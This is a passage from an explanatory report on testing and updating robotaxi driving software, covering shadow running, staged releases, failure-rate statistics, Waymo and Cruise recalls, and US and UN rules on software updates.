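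In shadow running, the new version runs on the vehicle, receives live sensor data and plans a path, but the old version keeps control. Software records where the two disagree. This tests the new version in real traffic without letting it cause a crash. It works well for an anomaly detector because engineers can count the detector's false alarms directly.

For a planner, however, shadow running is an open-loop test. If the new version would have changed lanes, nobody can observe how the surrounding drivers would have reacted. Because the old version is driving, it also keeps returning the vehicle to positions it handles well, so the new version's small errors cannot build up. Engineers can recreate cases where the two versions disagree in a closed-loop simulator, but the result depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

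A staged release gives the new version control of a few vehicles first, then of the rest of the fleet if those few perform well. It is the only one of these methods that tests the complete vehicle in real traffic, and it limits how many people a bad update can affect. The first vehicles need to drive in the same conditions as the rest, because an update that fails in snow could pass a trial in Phoenix and then fail in a colder city. Engineers also need a quick way to restore the old version.

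### What miles and scenarios can show about rare failures

If failures occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. If a fleet drives 3 million miles without a certain kind of failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure happens less than once per million miles, but we can't rule it out.

The table applies this rule to a staged release. It compares a trial on 30 vehicles with a fleet of 3,000, assuming each vehicle drives 200 miles a day.

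| True failure rate | Miles for a 95% chance of seeing one | 30 vehicles | 3,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 5 days | About an hour |
| One in 1 million miles | 3 million | 500 days | 5 days |
| One in 100 million miles | 300 million | 137 years | 500 days |

A short trial can catch an update that often blocks traffic, but it provides almost no information about rare fatal crashes. Frequent updates make the problem worse, because miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. If the company replaced the software every two months, the whole fleet would drive about 36 million miles with each version, far short of 300 million.

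Showing that an update made a rare failure less frequent takes even more driving than observing the failure. Suppose the old version fails once in a million miles and the new one half as often. Each version would need to drive about 45 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Engineers can get earlier evidence from more frequent events, such as hard braking or near misses, but an update may change these without changing the number of crashes. For example, a version that brakes more cautiously could brake hard more often but have fewer collisions.

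The same rule applies to scenarios. A planner that passed all 56 of ContinualDrive's core tests could still fail in up to 5% of similar situations, and one that passed all 630 in the expanded panel could fail in up to 0.5%. These limits hold only if the scenarios are a random sample of those situations.

Simulated scenarios can reveal a fault with far less testing than ordinary driving when engineers know what to test. Suppose a vehicle meets a lane closure with missing signs once every 10,000 miles and crashes in 1% of these encounters. That is one crash per million miles on average, so engineers would need about 3 million miles of ordinary driving for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Simulating 300 varied lane closures with missing signs would give the same chance if they resembled the real ones closely enough. But if nobody had thought of missing signs, all the simulated closures would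 have signs, and running more of them would not reveal the fault.

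## What robotaxi recalls show about missed and relearned conditions

Closed freeway lanes led to two recalls of Waymo's robotaxis in 2026. The second came less than five months after the company installed the fix from the first on every affected vehicle. In the United States, a recall means that a manufacturer has notified the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, of a safety defect and must remedy it. Robotaxi operators can usually do this by sending new software to the vehicles.

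The recall reports are the best public record of what went wrong, but they are Waymo's own account and do not describe how the company trains its driving software. Any of the fixes could have involved new training data, a hand-written rule or both.

### The June recall

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and 13 events. In Phoenix, vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the vehicles' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

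The Phoenix vehicles did not recognise the signs. The cause in the Bay Area is less clear. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first problem requires better perception, while the second requires different priorities, because a vehicle could detect the cones and still swerve into the closed lane to avoid slow traffic.

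The report lists the meetings of Waymo's safety committees but not who first noticed the problem. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area robotaxis, who said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. His description suggests that the car drove erratically, but it does not show that the software had detected anything unfamiliar.

Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in the 17 June version of its report to NHTSA, but gave more detail in the July version. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the vehicle when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned closures and gave its remote agents more ways to help a vehicle that enters a construction zone. It began installing the software on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and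 finished the installation by 29 June.

### The same situation in November

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's vehicles had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three vehicles entered lanes that construction crews had closed with cones.

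The next day, a robotaxi came upon a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the robotaxi tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. Like the truck carrying traffic lights, this was an unusual scene of familiar things.

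California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo halted freeway driving nationwide on 18 November and filed the recall the next day. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. At the end of November, the company was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping the vehicles off freeways as a temporary one.

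Whether the new recall concerns the same defect as June's depends on whether a defect is defined by its technical cause or by the road situation the software mishandles. The new recall is wider, covering closed lanes in general and including vehicles with Waymo's sixth-generation driving system, while June's covered only the fifth. The recall notice describes the software as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which could have a different technical cause. But the situation on 9 November was the same as on 18 May, a lane closed by cones for construction. The June fix therefore did not reliably solve the problem it was meant to solve, even if the technical cause has changed.

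The incident counts do not show whether the fix helped. There were 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet grew between the two periods, and Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the first. It is impossible to tell whether the incident rate rose or fell without the number of freeway miles driven or, better, the number of closures the vehicles met.

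### A fault that arrived with an update

The school-bus recall of December 2025 is the clearest case of an update that made vehicles worse. US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off.

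Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps the vehicle from obstructing priority vehicles, such as buses. The feature had not caused this fault until a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could classify a robotaxi stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the robotaxi would drive on.

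This is a negative flip in a commercial fleet, since the earlier version did not show the fault. The fault came from two components working together. The new prediction method could have looked like an improvement if engineers had tested only its forecast accuracy.

Waymo found the first known case, on 22 September, by monitoring its vehicles. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its vehicles now did better than human drivers in these situations. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November. In a 24 November email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA cited 19 incidents the district had documented and asked whether the company had developed an appropriate fix.

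In November 2026, NHTSA began a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said that most of the school bus incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

Most of the Waymo school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after the software fix, which shows that the fix was incomplete, but not that it had no effect. The first known incident came eight weeks before the installation was complete. If incidents had continued at the same rate for the 15 weeks between the end of the installation and the start of March, about 65% of the total would have come after the fix. A smaller share would mean that the rate had fallen. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny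 notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. If so, the vehicles have probably improved, although a citation requires somebody to report the vehicle. The incident on 22 September, for instance, led to no citation.

### Floods and hand signals

In April 2026, an empty robotaxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo identifies this behavior as the defect, writing that on faster roads the vehicle "may slow but not stop". A better novelty detector would not have helped, because the vehicle had already detected the water.

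Waymo responded on the same day by changing its maps and weather rules to keep vehicles away from fast roads that might flood. This reduced the risk without teaching the vehicles anything about water. In May, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

The second recall of November 2026 concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that, in the collision that led to the recall, a robotaxi followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. An order to stop still applies when a truck passes in front of the officer, so the vehicle has to remember it. In the school-bus fault, the vehicle also responded correctly at first but then moved off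 too early.

| Fault | Did the vehicle recognise the condition? | What did it do? | What part did updates play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | Yes | Stopped or slowed, then drove on | A release introduced the fault, and incidents continued after the fix |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Yes | Slowed but did not stop | None reported |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | No | Entered the construction zone | None reported |
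| Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | Unclear | Drove between the cones | Happened despite the April measures |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Not reliably | Entered the closed lane | Happened despite the June fix, and again after the 6 November update |
| Hand signals, 2026 | At first | Moved after losing sight of the officer | None reported |

Only the Phoenix events were clearly failures to recognise the condition. In at least three of the other cases, the vehicle detected what it needed to but chose or continued the wrong action.

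### Why the fixes did not last

Safety researcher Phil Koopman, who co-wrote the comparison of hazard definitions described earlier, argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* (June 2026) that the company had three times kept operating after a quick fix, only for the problem to return. The three problems involved school buses, floods and construction zones. Koopman doubts that an operator can track every hazard well enough to steer a fleet around them all.

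The record supports Koopman's argument in the cases of school buses and construction zones. The evidence is weaker for floods, because Waymo's recall report describes a single event and restrictions that began the same day. The events of autumn 2026, after Koopman's article, strengthen the argument because the June remedy was a full software release as well as restrictions.

Koopman also asks whether the problem is a side effect of a switch to end-to-end machine learning. That explanation would fit the results on forgetting in neural planners, but the recall reports neither confirm nor rule it out. Conventional software can have the same problem when a change in one component affects another.

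A simpler explanation is that closures vary. Crews arrange signs, cones, barriers and parked trucks in many ways and on many kinds of road, so a fix that covers the closures in the incident reports may fail on others. To tell this apart from forgetting, engineers would need to know how the closures of 9 November differed from those in Waymo's tests, and Waymo has not published those differences.

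### What crash rates add

Waymo bases the case for its vehicles on crashes rather than traffic violations. Rivers cites the company's claim that its vehicles are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. For such comparisons, Waymo compares its driverless vehicles' crashes per mile with a benchmark calculated from police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas.

A difference this large is hard to explain by chance. If the human benchmark predicts 40 serious crashes and the robotaxis have two, the reduction is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 99%.

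The choice of benchmark is harder to settle. Human drivers cover roads and weather that robotaxis avoid, and the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment. Adjusting for any of these could shrink the difference. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, while robotaxi operators have to, which makes robotaxis look worse in comparisons of minor damage. Waymo chooses and calculates these benchmarks itself, so independent replication would make the result more convincing.

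Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo's system and human drivers. NHTSA recorded that the system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, it would have reached roughly 250 million miles by the end of November 2026. At the US rate of about one death per 80 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance.

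A robotaxi fleet can also have a low crash rate despite a serious defect. None of the 24 freeway events from April to November led to a collision, so they do not appear in the crash statistics. But 24 events are too few to show that the risk is low. If one in 100 entries into a closed lane ended in a crash, there would still be a 79% chance of seeing none in 24. The data are compatible with a crash risk as high as 12% per entry, and construction workers on foot would be most at risk.

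Human drivers also pass school buses illegally and drive into closed lanes. Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. A robotaxi could do this less often than people do and still have a defect, because the legal test for a recall is whether the vehicle poses an unreasonable risk.

### A different failure at Cruise

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a different kind of failure in October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which braked but also hit her. The vehicle's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the vehicle over, dragging her about six metres.

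The software misclassified an unfamiliar event as a minor side impact, after which pulling over is a reasonable response. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software to keep them stationary after a crash like this one. By then, California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because regulators concluded that the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

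Waymo's freeway events were repeated many times without injuring anyone. Counting repetitions would have given Cruise no warning, because a single event caused a severe injury.

### What the rules ask of changing software

US federal law does not require approval before a company changes its driving software. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards. If they find a safety defect, they must notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a free remedy. Waymo, for example, decided on the flood recall on Friday 24 April, and NHTSA's acknowledgment letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dates the company's report to 1 May. If the first report contains only a temporary remedy, the company must later file an amended report describing the final one.

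This system corrects faults after they appear on the road. States can act sooner by restricting permits, as California did in November.

Countries that use type approval, including those in the European Union, check vehicles before sale. UN Regulation No. 156 requires the manufacturer to have a certified system for managing software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any approved function. If it does, the approval authority must decide whether the existing approval still applies. The manufacturer must also be able to identify the software version on each vehicle.

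Two further sets of rules cover the driving itself. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision. EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. It requires a safety management system and reports on safety events after the vehicles enter service.

None of these rules expressly allows a vehicle to change its own driving model between reviewed releases. US federal law comes closest because it requires no approval for any change, but the manufacturer remains responsible for whatever the vehicle learns. Regulation No. 156 fits this kind of learning poorly because it defines an update as a package that brings the software to a new version. A vehicle that adjusts its own weights receives no package and keeps the same version number. A manufacturer could argue that the definition does not cover such learning, but an authority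 could hardly let a vehicle drift from its approved behaviour.

Technical standards take the same approach as the type-approval rules. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 require engineers to analyse how a change affects safety. ISO 24089 covers how companies prepare and deliver updates, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles. UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and the company must keep it current as the vehicle and its surroundings change. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

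### Learning on the vehicle or through reviewed releases

The argument for letting vehicles learn on their own is that they could adapt faster. Waymo finished installing its school-bus fix eight weeks after the first known incident and its June remedy six weeks after the Bay Area events, whereas road crews may remove a lane closure within hours. Seven vehicles entered closed lanes on 18 May, so lessons from the first could in principle have kept the other six out.

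Reviewed releases also failed in these cases. The school-bus fault came with a normal release, and Waymo validated its fix before installing it. A shared release spreads a fault to many vehicles. The August 2025 software affected 3,067 of them, whereas an error learned by one vehicle could stay with that vehicle.

But the freeway events were also near misses, which a vehicle can learn to treat as normal. None of them ended in a collision, so a system that checked only for crashes could learn that driving in a lane behind cones is an acceptable way to pass slow traffic. The vehicle had no reliable signal of its own that it had done something wrong. Passengers, police, regulators and Waymo's staff made that judgement.

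Faults would also be harder to trace if each vehicle had its own weights. Waymo defined the school-bus recall by software version, starting with the release of 20 August and ending before that of 5 November. With separate weights, the company would have to test every vehicle to find the faulty ones, and installing the previous version would erase everything the vehicles without the fault had learned.

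The biggest problem would be testing. A failure that occurs once every 10,000 miles would probably show up within 30,000 miles of driving. A large fleet with identical software can drive that far in about an hour, but a single vehicle would need 150 days. If that vehicle kept learning, its software would change during the test.

An operator can gain much of the speed without changing the driving model. The first vehicle to encounter a closed lane can report it, and the operator can mark the lane as closed on the map for the whole fleet. Waymo's flood restrictions worked this way and took effect the same day. A map entry is easy to inspect and delete, and it applies to one place, so an error does little damage elsewhere. This method fails when the first vehicle does not notice the closure, as in Phoenix, so the operator also needs reports from road agencies and passengers.

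Regulators could go slightly further and let vehicles make only cautious changes on their own, such as avoiding a road or slowing down, within limits set in a reviewed release. Even these changes need a check, because a vehicle that learns to stop too readily can block an ambulance. The case for skipping review is much weaker for changes that make a vehicle less cautious, such as learning that it may pass a certain kind of barrier, because the benefit is a shorter trip and the risk falls on people who never agreed to it.
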